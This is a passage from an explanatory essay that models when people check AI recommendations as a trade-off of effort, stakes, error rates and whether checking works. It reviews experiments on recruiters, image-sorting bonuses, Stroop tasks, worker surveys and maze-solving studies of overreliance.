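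*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models people who can gather more information after receiving advice, and assumes that information takes more effort to gather the more it reduces uncertainty. The paper proves that AI advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states of the world, such as a patient having a disease or not. With three or more states, advice can make decisions worse, because it may leave someone confident enough to stop investigating when a further test would have improved the decision. Stopping is still the best choice for that person, given the effort of investigating. The guarantee for two states doesn't cover checks that take a fixed amount of effort to start. That fixed effort is how the improved AI system led to more uncaught errors in the earlier example.

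An institution can try to close the gap with money. Holstein and colleagues calculate that a bonus of λ/P_H for each right answer a user reaches alone would exactly offset the effort, so that the user accepts only when the AI system is at least as accurate as they are. In the earlier example, this bonus is about 0.24. A reward for catching errors instead adds to L. For any checking to be worthwhile, L must exceed c/(kp), which is 12.5 when p is 0.02 and 250 when p is 0.001. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, Bastani and Cachon found in a similar analysis that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI accuracy improves.

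More checking isn't always better for the institution either. The user who accepted the advice of an AI system that was right 76% of the time gave up accuracy worth 0.18 to save effort worth 0.2. If the saved effort goes to another patient, a hospital might prefer the user to accept. A high rate of uncaught errors therefore doesn't by itself show that people are checking too little. That also depends on how much harm the errors do and what else the users could have done with the effort of checking.

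### What the model predicts

The checking model makes several predictions that experiments can test, ideally by changing one term at a time.

- Users should check more when an uncaught error would cost them more. A loss that falls on other people should matter only as far as the user cares about it.
- Higher stakes should have little effect on users who believe that checking won't find errors, because pL(1 − e^(−ks)) is close to zero when k is.
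- Making checks more effective should reduce uncaught errors but can change effort in either direction. With the numbers in the table, doubling k lowers the best effort from 1.39 to 1.04 when p is 0.10, and raises it from zero to 0.24 when p is 0.02.
- A higher effort cost should reduce checking. So should other work waiting, if it raises the cost of spending time on a check.
- Checking should depend on how reliable the AI system seems. Anything that lowers the user's estimate of p should reduce checking, even if the system is no more accurate than before.
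- Users who learn that an AI system has improved should check less and catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.
- Users with many recommendations to review should concentrate on those where an error is likely, costly and possible to find.

The second prediction is more informative than the first. Someone who followed a rule to be careful with important decisions would also check more when the stakes were high, but would do so even if they thought checking was useless.

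Lijo tested two predictions of this kind, using an AI model as the reviewer to check figures in briefs that another AI system had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer the drafter's true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it switched between checking almost nothing and almost everything. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo's instructions gave the reviewer the costs of checking and of errors, whereas people have to judge these for themselves.

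## The payoff of catching an AI error

The payoff of checking a recommendation is the loss that the check is expected to prevent. In the checking model it can't exceed pL, the error probability multiplied by the loss from an uncaught error, and it reaches that limit only if the check is certain to find any error. Suppose an uncaught error causes a loss of 100. A perfect check is then worth 25 on average if 25% of recommendations are wrong, 15 if 15% are wrong, and 1 if 1% are wrong. The payoff falls because each check is less likely to find an error, even though each uncaught error still does as much harm.

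The user has to estimate the loss from an error, L, as well as its probability, p. A published accuracy figure gives only an average, and a user may be able to tell that some recommendations are more doubtful than others. Because the payoff is the product of p and L, it is the same for a system that makes one mistake in every ten recommendations, with a loss of 10, as for a system that makes one in every thousand, with a loss of 1,000. Other things being equal, the theory predicts that people who know these figures will check both systems equally hard. But someone who has never seen the rarer, more serious mistake may assume it doesn't happen.

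### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI system is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform. Each read 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview for a software engineering job, judging them on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each candidate had done in mathematics.

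Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems. One system's recommendations were right about 75% of the time, another's about 85%, and the third's more than 99%. Recruiters with AI knew how accurate their system was, and those with the two less accurate systems also knew that the mistakes tended to be on close calls. Everyone practised on 12 applications and learned after each whether they had been right. The results come from the other 32 applications, which had no feedback. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

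The table adds his estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Over 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI system | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system and followed its advice less often, as the checking model predicts. The number of times they clicked to open sections of an application did not differ reliably. Effort did not fall any further when the AI system was almost perfect, although checking it was then nearly pointless. This may be because people hired to assess applications feel that they ought to read them.

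The 85% system also didn't make recruiters noticeably quicker than those who had no AI. The time gap arose because the 75% system slowed people down. They may have checked it more because it made more errors, or it may have contradicted their own opinions more often and so given them more to think about. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Dell'Acqua's best-known claim is that recruiters with the 75% system made better decisions than those with the 85% system. The evidence for this depends on how accuracy is scored. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p-value 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the difference was larger but still borderline, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the adjustments.

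Later accounts tend to leave this out. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, an article from Harvard Business School's AI Institute, calls the results "clear and striking". *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI also did worse than those with none. In Dell'Acqua's data, they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

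"Falling asleep at the wheel" is also a doubtful description of what went wrong. Recruiters with the 85% system were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation unread. They disagreed with the system in 26% of cases, but it was wrong in only about 15%, so they must have overruled it in at least 11% of cases when it was right. Rejecting good advice led to more wrong decisions than any passive acceptance of bad advice.

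Dell'Acqua's formal model predicts that better AI can lead to worse decisions partly because it assumes that people who make the effort are always right. A correct decision is worth 1 and effort reduces the payoff by C, so the user does the work only when the chance that the AI system is wrong exceeds C. If C is 0.1, a user with useless AI always does the work and never makes a mistake. A user whose AI system is 92% likely to be right accepts its answer and is wrong 8% of the time. But the recruiters who had no AI were right only 72% of the time, so in this task people gave up much less by not trying than the model assumes.

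The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people spend more time on an AI system's recommendations when they know it is often wrong, but weak evidence that worse AI produces better decisions. The results are also of limited use for understanding fluent written drafts, because the 75% and 85% systems were prediction algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, and the near-perfect one reported each candidate's true quality.

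### Paying people to work alone

An experimenter can change what people earn instead of changing the AI system's accuracy. Holstein and colleagues tested their proposed bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, participants saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or sort the image themselves. If they chose to sort it themselves, they went to another screen that no longer showed the AI system's answer.

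Participants were in three groups of 60, and each person could earn up to £1.80 on top of a fixed fee. The baseline group earned 6p for each right answer. The static bonus group earned 3p for each right answer, and another 3p if they had chosen to solve. The dynamic bonus group also earned 3p for each right answer, plus a 6p bonus for solving correctly, but only when the AI system's confidence was low.

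| | Baseline | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accepted, where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Correct, where people usually do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accepted, where AI usually does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

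Both bonuses reduced overreliance in Holstein and colleagues' sense, because people accepted fewer AI answers on images where human judgment tends to be better. People also accepted far fewer AI answers on images where the AI tends to be better. Only the dynamic bonus was followed by higher accuracy on the images where human judgment tends to be better.

The fall in acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but the changes in accuracy are less convincing. Holstein and colleagues report them as statistically significant, using a test that gave some participants more weight than others. But the overall differences were about a tenth of a standard deviation, and even the gain from 49.9% to 57.3% was only a quarter of a standard deviation. An ordinary comparison between two groups of 60 would probably not detect effects that small.

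Participants could game the static bonus because it rewarded them for choosing to solve, whether or not they then solved the problem themselves. Someone who agreed with the AI system could remember its answer, choose to solve, and select the same answer on the next screen. If it was right, they earned 6p instead of 3p. People chose to solve and then gave the AI system's answer 45% of the time with the static bonus, 32% with the dynamic bonus and 17% at baseline.

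Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, which becomes more common when people solve more problems. But several participants described the tactic in their comments, and the static group completed more images than the baseline group, which would be surprising if they had been thinking harder about each one. The dynamic bonus gave participants fewer chances to benefit from copying because it disappeared when the AI system was confident, which is when its answers were most worth copying.

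The dynamic group seems to have worked harder, as they reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying average accuracy by the average number of images completed gives roughly 15 correct answers per person, compared with 16 at baseline, so their small gain in accuracy may not have made up for the lost time. Whether fewer but more accurate answers are an improvement depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than an unfinished one.

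Participants in this experiment couldn't inspect an AI answer and correct it, so the results concern the choice between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem themselves. A bonus for catching errors might work differently. It would be harder to earn by copying, but it could encourage people to find fault with correct answers.

### When higher stakes only take longer

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (University of Milano-Bicocca), Introzzi varied the stakes without rewarding any particular way of reaching an answer. Participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second, judged which way most of the coherently moving dots were going, and rated their confidence. They then saw the trial's stakes and an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They could gain €20 or lose €10 on high-stakes trials, and gain €1 or lose €0.50 on low-stakes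 trials. Their pay depended on the average across trials, so a single high-stakes answer affected it less than these amounts suggest.

In the first experiment, with 44 people, the stakes changed from trial to trial. Participants took 4.31 seconds over the final answer when the stakes were high and 3.56 seconds when they were low, but they were right about half the time in both cases. In the second, with 55 people, the stakes stayed the same for a whole block of trials. The difference in time shrank to less than 0.2 seconds, and accuracy did not reliably differ between high stakes (55.3%) and low stakes (54.1%). The stakes did not reliably change how far people moved towards the adviser's answer in either experiment.

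Introzzi concludes that monetary incentives take up mental resources without improving how people use advice. That may be too broad, because the dots had vanished by the time participants saw the advice, so they couldn't gather more evidence before giving their final answer. A doctor who becomes worried about a draft can open the patient's chart. Participants could still spend longer weighing their own answer against the adviser's, and Introzzi's statistical model of the best possible answer suggests that they had room to improve. In the second experiment, participants could usually tell what a trial was worth before the dots appeared, so they could have watched more closely when the stakes were high. Yet 44.7% of their first answers were correct with high stakes, hardly more than the 44.0% with low stakes.

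Raising the stakes can also fail to improve accuracy visibly when people already check carefully. In the checking model, with p = 0.10, k = 1 and c = 0.25, raising L from 10 to 20 adds 0.69 units of effort and increases the share of errors caught from 75% to 87.5%. Raising L from 100 to 200 adds the same amount of effort but increases the share caught only from 97.5% to 98.75%. In an experiment at these higher stakes, the extra time would be much easier to measure than the extra accuracy.

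Neither explanation fully accounts for the slower responses in Introzzi's experiments. If participants had believed that more thought was useless, then under the EVC equation they would have made no extra effort at any stakes. They may have believed that more thought would help, or the extra time may have been hesitation rather than effort. In the first experiment, they were slightly less confident in their final answers when the stakes were high.

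Introzzi also compared an adviser as accurate as the participant with a more accurate one. People moved further towards the better adviser's answers and were more often right as a result. They took slightly longer with the better adviser, by about 0.3 seconds in the first experiment and 0.2 in the second, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time when their AI system was better. The extra time only mildly challenges the idea that reliable advice reduces checking, since nobody could check the advice against the dots, and people may need longer to make larger revisions.

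### Rewards for success and penalties for failure

The gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one can have different effects, even when the amounts are equal. Leng, Yee and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, varied the two separately in a version of the Stroop task. Thirty-two people named as many print colours as they liked in periods of 8 to 12 seconds. Before each period, they learned whether a right answer would earn 1 cent or 10, and whether a wrong one would lose 1 cent or 10.

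When the reward was larger, people answered faster, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the penalty was larger, they answered more slowly and made fewer mistakes. Yee, Prater Fahey and colleagues found much the same in a brain-scanning study of 94 people (*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the distinct motivational influences of reward and punishment*, 2025), except that larger rewards also made people somewhat less accurate. Both research teams include Shenhav, so the 2025 study is not an independent replication.

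Leng and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of EVC theory in which people try to earn as much as possible per second, after allowing for the cost of effort. Leaving out that cost, their formula is:

earnings per second = (reward × chance of being right − penalty × chance of being wrong) / time per answer

Suppose a quick answer takes 1 second and is right 90% of the time, while a careful one takes 1.5 seconds and is right 98% of the time.

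| | Quick answers | Careful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, penalty 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Reward 10, penalty 1 | 8.90 | 6.52 |
| Reward 1, penalty 10 | −0.10 | 0.52 |

A larger reward makes quick answers more attractive because every second spent on one answer delays earning on the next, while a larger penalty makes the extra half-second worthwhile. In the full model, people can also concentrate harder, which makes them faster and more accurate but takes effort. Leng and colleagues' analysis suggests that larger rewards mainly made people concentrate harder and also settle for slightly less evidence, while larger penalties made them wait for more evidence.

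By analogy, a reviewer paid for each AI draft they process might work quickly and check little, while one penalized for each error they miss might check slowly. This is a prediction, since neither experiment involved AI advice. Participants could also keep earning only by answering more items, so the pattern might differ for a reviewer with a fixed number of drafts and no reason to hurry.

A penalty for missed errors also differs from the penalty in the Stroop experiments, which applied to every wrong answer, so participants could avoid it only by naming the colour correctly. A reviewer who loses money for approving a faulty draft, but not for rejecting a sound one, can avoid the loss by rejecting anything doubtful. That reviewer might let few errors through without checking any more carefully.

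## Whether checking is believed to work

A larger penalty for missed errors gives people a reason to check only if they think checking will help. In EVC theory, efficacy is how much additional effort raises the chance of the desired outcome. When someone reviews AI advice, efficacy depends on whether they can find an error by trying harder and whether finding it will change the outcome. A law student has little reason to check an AI-drafted contract for a missing clause if they wouldn't spot it however long they looked. An experienced lawyer might spot it at once, but also has little reason to check if the client will sign whatever the AI system produces.

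The checking model already has a term, k, for how well effort finds errors, but it assumes that an error does no harm once the user has found it. Suppose instead that finding an error prevents the loss only with probability r. Then

EVC(s) = r × pL(1 − e^(−ks)) − cs

With the earlier illustrative values (p = 0.10, L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25), a reviewer whose corrections always count should apply 1.39 units of effort. If half of them count, the best effort is 0.69. If a quarter or fewer count, the reviewer should not check, even though their ability to find errors has not changed.

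### Pay that does not depend on performance

Frömer, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation*, tested whether people try harder when their performance affects the outcome. Participants did a Stroop task, pressing a key to identify the colour each word was printed in. Before each word, a cue told them whether they could earn $0.10 or $1.00, and whether their performance would decide if they got it. If so, they had to answer correctly within 750 milliseconds. Otherwise, a random draw decided, with odds that matched how often they had recently earned the money through performance. For a given amount, the two conditions therefore differed only in whether trying helped, not in expected reward or difficulty.

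The table shows how much faster people gave correct answers in the first two studies.

| | Study 1 (21 people) | Study 2 (44 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | 9.8 ms (p = 0.002) | 5.0 ms (p = 0.004) |
| Pay depends on performance | 14.9 ms (p < 0.001) | 5.9 ms (p = 0.016) |
| Extra effect of a larger reward when pay depends on performance | 9.8 ms (p = 0.116) | 9.2 ms (p = 0.009) |

These differences are small compared with the roughly 650 milliseconds that a correct answer took in Study 2. The last row is the most specific to EVC theory, which predicts that a larger reward should matter more when effort helps to earn it. Study 1 didn't reliably show this, perhaps because it had so few participants, but Study 3 did (p = 0.027). Its 35 participants saw four reward levels, from $0.10 to $0.80, and four probabilities that their performance would decide the payment, from 25% to 100%.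 They answered faster as either the reward or the probability rose. In all the studies, people made no more mistakes when they answered faster, so they were probably concentrating harder rather than rushing.

In Study 2, Frömer and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). Two signals, the P3b and the contingent negative variation, were stronger when the reward was larger and when performance counted. The P3b follows the cue and is associated with evaluating it. The contingent negative variation builds up just before the word appears and is associated with preparing for it. Only the contingent negative variation showed the combined effect, with reward making more difference when performance counted. The researchers infer that the brain evaluates reward and efficacy separately before combining them, but the evidence for the combined effect is borderline (p = 0.046).

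The researchers expected people's pupils to be larger when either the reward or the efficacy was high. Instead, reward made no detectable difference, and pupils were smaller when efficacy was high. The researchers suggest that when performance didn't count, people were more aroused because they didn't know whether a random draw would pay. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, but the result makes it less likely that people answered faster just because they were more aroused.

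People also kept trying when their performance couldn't affect their pay at all. Frömer and colleagues suggest that people may dislike making mistakes, find it demanding to keep adjusting their effort, or be used to effort being rewarded in everyday life. For similar reasons, a reviewer might keep reading AI drafts carefully for a while after learning that nobody acts on their corrections. The reviewer would also have to learn this from experience, whereas participants saw a cue before every word that showed whether their performance could affect their pay. Because all the participants could do the task, the experiments provide little evidence about people who doubt their ability to find errors.

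### When checking becomes too hard

People often try harder as a task gets more difficult, and then give up. Frömer and colleagues explain this pattern with EVC theory, but they kept difficulty constant, so they didn't test the explanation. As in the earlier numerical example, trying harder is worthwhile only while it improves the odds of success enough to justify the extra effort.

As errors become harder to find, the checking model produces the same pattern. The table uses the same values as before, with r = 1.

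| Effectiveness of checking (k) | Best effort | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.04 | 87.5% |
| 1 | 1.39 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% |

The best effort peaks at about 1.5, between the second and third rows, but the share of errors caught falls with every row. A doctor might therefore spend longest on drafts slightly outside their specialty, catch fewer errors in them than in familiar ones, and barely check drafts about a field they don't know. A quick approval could mean that the draft was easy to check or that the doctor thought checking it was hopeless. If corrections stop counting, the best effort falls without rising first.

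Raising the stakes can lead people to resume checking if errors are hard, but not impossible, to find. When k is 0.25, doubling the loss from 10 to 20 makes 2.77 units of effort worthwhile, enough to catch half the errors. When k is zero, checking isn't worthwhile however large the loss is.

How well checking works also depends on the method. Someone who can't judge a translation by reading it can ask a person who speaks the language. In EVC terms, asking is a control signal with a different identity, and it may be worth choosing even when closer reading is useless.

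### What workers report about their confidence

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. They also rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in doing each task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the output.

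Confidence in evaluating the output comes closest to a belief that checking will find errors. Each extra point of this confidence was associated with about 36% higher odds of reporting critical thinking. Each extra point of confidence in doing the task alone was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in the AI system with odds about half as high. The checking model predicts this pattern if people who are confident in the AI system expect fewer errors and people who are confident in themselves expect to find more of them.

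Participants' comments illustrate both ways in which checking can seem useless. In the survey, 58 people described obstacles to inspecting an AI response, such as not knowing enough about the subject, and 72 described being unable to improve a response. One of the 72 had asked for a different fix to some code, but the AI system kept recommending the same wrong one. Finding the error was little help unless they could fix it another way. Someone who used AI to write marketing campaigns left the checking to colleagues. Checking first changes little if those colleagues will find any error anyway, but errors will be missed if the colleagues assume the writer has already caught them.

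The survey can't show that confidence causes people to check. Checking a response thoroughly may make people more confident about evaluating it, which would produce the same correlation. "Critical thinking" also covered more than checking, including setting goals and rewriting prompts. Lee and colleagues note that participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less effort into thinking critically about it, and that people's confidence may not match their skill. Participants also chose which tasks to describe, and they may have forgotten times when they accepted an answer without thinking about it. The survey is better evidence of how people explain their checking than of how much they check.

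### When an AI system withholds advice

An experiment on AI abstention, in which a system sometimes declines to give advice, suggests that confidence in one's own judgment can make advice more tiring to use. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants gave an answer, saw a message from the AI system, and could then change their answer. Each question had two good answers, and the AI system only recommended one of them.

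One group received advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI system would give advice when it was likely to be useful, but it withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure acceptance. They classed the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest as experts.

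| | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Mental burden, self-rated experts (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, others (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Switched to the AI answer, self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Switched to the AI answer, others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention reduced the burden only for self-rated experts. It also made them more willing to take advice relative to the others, whose willingness fell by a small amount that could be due to chance. EVC theory offers a plausible explanation. People who think they can judge financial advice will compare each recommendation with their own opinion, so they save effort when there is no recommendation. People who doubt their judgment may compare less, and without advice they have to solve the problem themselves. But the experiment didn't measure how hard people checked or whether they thought checking would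 work.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the experts were more willing to take advice because they found it less of a burden. But they estimate that the lighter burden raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points, out of a total difference of about 15. They also measured burden only once, at the end, so some people may have found the advice less of a burden because they had already become more willing to take it.

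People's beliefs about their expertise mattered more than their performance. The accuracy of their first answers did not predict how abstention affected them. When self-rated experts who received advice every time gave a wrong first answer, they switched to the AI recommendation 56.7% of the time early in the experiment and 41.4% of the time later, although this decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Those who did not switch rejected good advice and kept a wrong answer, so if they checked the advice first, checking did not help them.

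### When it is reasonable not to check

Someone can be worse than an AI system at a task and still find its mistakes, as with the highlighted path through the maze. So people shouldn't always accept advice from a system just because it is more accurate than they are.

Suppose an AI system is right 90 times in 100, while a specialist working alone would be right 80 times and a trainee 60 times. The specialist fixes five of the AI system's ten errors but replaces two of its correct answers with wrong ones, so checking raises the total from 90 to 93. The trainee fixes two errors but replaces nine correct answers with wrong ones, so checking lowers the total to 83. The AI system is more accurate than either person working alone, but only the trainee would get more answers right by accepting its answers unchecked. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 85% system were in the trainee's position, since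 they would have made better decisions by following every recommendation.

If the specialist wrongly believes that they are no better at checking than the trainee, they will also accept everything, which makes sense given that belief, but three more answers in every hundred will be wrong. Stolicyn and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake in their model of depression. A 40% reduction in simulated people's belief that effort affects the result lowered accuracy on the memory test from about 90% to 79%, although effort was as useful as before. Reducing the value of a right answer by 79% had almost the same effect on accuracy, so either change could explain poor performance.

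Even when checking really is useless, that justifies skipping the check but doesn't by itself justify accepting the advice. Whether to accept it still depends on how often the AI system is wrong and how much harm an error would do. A person who can't evaluate an AI answer about a drug dose gains nothing by rereading it, but they shouldn't necessarily follow it when they could ask a pharmacist.

To test whether reviewers' low expectations of checking are accurate, a researcher could give them 20 correct and 20 faulty recommendations, ask how many faults they expect to find, and then pay them to check carefully. Reviewers who expect to find few faults but find many have underestimated what checking can do. The faults should resemble the AI system's real ones, and the test should allow the methods reviewers could use at work, such as looking things up.

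The researcher would also have to account for how common errors are in real use. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of the 20 faults and wrongly rejects one of the 20 correct recommendations. If 10% of real recommendations are wrong, a reviewer with the same rates would catch 6 errors and reject 4.5 correct answers per hundred recommendations. If 2% are wrong, the reviewer would catch 1.2 errors and reject 4.9 correct answers. If every rejected correct answer leads to a mistake and all mistakes are equally harmful, this reviewer should check the less accurate system's advice and accept the more accurate system's advice without checking.

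A user can run a rougher version of this test by recording their verdicts on AI recommendations and comparing them with the right answers once those are known. It also helps to record what happened after each correction, because a reviewer who finds most errors may still be right that nobody acts on their corrections. An experimenter could test the effect of that belief by adapting the design of Frömer and colleagues, telling some reviewers that their corrections will stand and others that a random draw will decide whether they do.

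Showing reviewers their own test results would help identify why they don't check. If people who had underestimated themselves then begin to check more, that mistaken belief was probably why they hadn't before. If they still accept everything, they more likely don't care enough about the errors or find checking too much effort.

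## The effort cost of checking

A reviewer who cares about errors and expects to find them may still accept a recommendation because checking it takes too much effort. This effort is the cost c in the checking model, and it probably has several sources even leaving aside fatigue and other uses of the reviewer's time. To find the fault in the norovirus draft, a doctor has to reconstruct the problem by working out which test the sample is for, and hold the draft's advice in mind while comparing it with the chart. If the last ten drafts needed only a glance, the doctor also has to switch from skimming to close reading.

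The EVC equation has no separate term for that last change. It subtracts an amount that depends on how hard a person concentrates, regardless of what they were doing a moment earlier.

### Switching from relaxed to focused attention

Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool (2026), in *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?*, tested whether people avoid changing how hard they concentrate. In the first experiment, 64 students repeatedly chose between two decks of cards. Each choice produced 12 pictures of animals, each with an animal's name printed across it, and the student had to identify the picture and ignore the word. In both decks, half the words matched their pictures. One deck grouped matches and mismatches into runs, so it switched between them only twice in every 12 pictures, while the other switched nine times. The researchers reasoned that people relax when the word matches and concentrate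 when it clashes, so the deck with nine switches should make them change their level of concentration more often.

The students chose the deck with fewer changes 57.8% of the time, and a preregistered replication found the same preference. Another 86 students showed a similarly strong tendency to avoid a deck in which most of the words clashed. They chose the easier deck 56.6% of the time. The deck with fewer changes didn't make people reliably faster, so they weren't just choosing the quicker work. Most couldn't explain their preference beyond saying that a deck felt easier or smoother.

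The researchers then examined whether people would accept more distraction to avoid switching. An experiment with 120 students found no preference for less distraction or fewer switches, perhaps because the decks differed too little. Another experiment used decks that differed more and asked 130 people to report the direction of an arrow surrounded by misleading ones. Participants chose the less distracting deck 60.9% of the time when it also had fewer switches, and 55.6% of the time when it had more. The effect of switching was modest (p = 0.032).

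It is less certain that people were avoiding changes in concentration. If the students in the first experiment had relaxed after a matching word, a clashing word should have slowed them more than it did after another clashing word. Clashing words slowed them by 77 milliseconds after a match and 64 after a clash, a difference that could easily be chance. Ileri-Tayar and colleagues use this result to argue that uneven performance didn't cause the preference, but it also leaves little direct evidence that the students' concentration was changing from one picture to the next.

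If switching does have a cost, it matters most to someone who needs to check only occasionally. Suppose that moving from skimming to close reading costs 0.1, on top of the effort of reading. In the checking model, with L = 10, k = 1 and c = 0.25, checking a recommendation that has a 5% chance of being wrong brings a net benefit of about 0.08. That is less than 0.1, so a single such recommendation isn't worth the switch. Checking three in a row is worthwhile, because the total benefit is 0.23 and the user switches only once. A user might therefore check a doubtful recommendation when it arrives with others like it, but not when it arrives alone.

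A user could also avoid switching by reading everything with the same moderate attention, but this would waste effort on safe drafts and miss errors in doubtful ones. These are predictions about AI advice, and the size of the effect can't be estimated from the deck experiments because their timing was so different. A new picture or set of arrows appeared about once a second, whereas a doctor might skim for twenty minutes before meeting a draft that needs care.

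### Five experiments with mazes

The main evidence here on the cost of checking AI advice itself comes from five experiments that Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. Online participants had to pick the true exit of a maze from four possibilities, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies did about as well, at 83.5%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people accepted.

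Some participants saw only the maze exit that the AI system had chosen. Others also saw the system's route to that exit, which served as an explanation. Whenever the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could catch the error by tracing the route carefully. Those who didn't see the route could check the answer only by solving the maze themselves.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
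|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether a highlighted route appeared | The route reduced overreliance only on the largest mazes |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted route or written directions | Less overreliance with the highlighted route |
| 3 | 286 | How obvious the route made an error | Less overreliance when errors were more obvious |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Less overreliance at 50 cents |
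| 5 | 76 | The price of seeing a route | People gave up more for routes that saved more effort |

The samples overlap, because Studies 2 and 3 reused participants from earlier studies, and the total is 731 people.

In Study 1 the mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. When people saw only the AI system's answer, they overrelied on it more in the medium mazes than in the small ones. Highlighting the route made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small mazes, as Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted. It didn't reliably reduce overreliance in the medium mazes either, though they had expected it to. In the largest mazes it did reduce overreliance, and in an exploratory analysis people also got more answers right.

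In Study 2, another 170 people received the route as a list of directions, such as left, up, right. The list contained the same information as the highlighted route, but the reader had to match each word to a step in the maze. On both medium and large mazes, people overrelied more with the list than with the highlighted route. They overrelied about as much with the list as with no explanation, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI system more.

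Study 3 was exploratory and added only 31 people. For 16, a wrong route stopped at the wall it was about to cross. For the other 15, it turned blue after crossing the wall. Those 15 accepted no wrong answers, but each saw only three, so this is weak evidence that overreliance can disappear. The colour also left them little to check, and an AI system that could mark its own mistakes this way would already have the information it needed to avoid them.

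In Study 4, each person worked on large mazes, earning 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The larger payment reduced overreliance. Extra effort could help these participants because they could go back to the evidence, whereas the people in Introzzi's experiments had to decide after the dots had vanished. The highlighted route, which made checking easier, reduced overreliance more than the higher pay did, by 2.47 compared with 0.93 on the scale of the researchers' statistical models.

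### Putting a price on effort

Study 5 used cognitive effort discounting, a method that estimates how much money a person would give up to avoid effort. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for a maze that showed only the AI system's answer and 50 credits for an easier one that also showed the route. The next offer for the easier maze fell to 25 credits if they took it and rose to 75 if they refused. After five such choices, the gap between 100 and the final offer was roughly what the route was worth to them.

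People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one, and about 19 more credits (about 2 cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions. They therefore valued routes more in the same conditions that had tended to reduce overreliance in the earlier studies.

These prices may not measure effort alone. Participants earned bonuses for right answers, and a route could help them be right as well as save them work. Suppose someone expects to be right 80% of the time with only the AI system's answer, and 95% of the time with the route. If the harder option pays 100 credits for a right answer, it is worth 80 credits on average, about the same as an option that pays 84 credits and includes the route. That person would give up about 16 credits for the route even if thinking took no effort. To isolate effort, an experimenter would have to make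 success equally likely in both options. Fleming and colleagues tried to do this by matching time limits to each person's speed.

### When an explanation changes the decision

A numerical example shows why the highlighted route helped only in some conditions. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 and the AI system is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer is worth 8 on average and takes no effort. If solving the maze or following the route always leads to the right answer, either is worthwhile only when its effort cost is less than 2. The effort costs in the table are made up.

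| | Solve the maze | Follow a highlighted route | Follow written directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Large maze | 5 | 1.5 | 4 |

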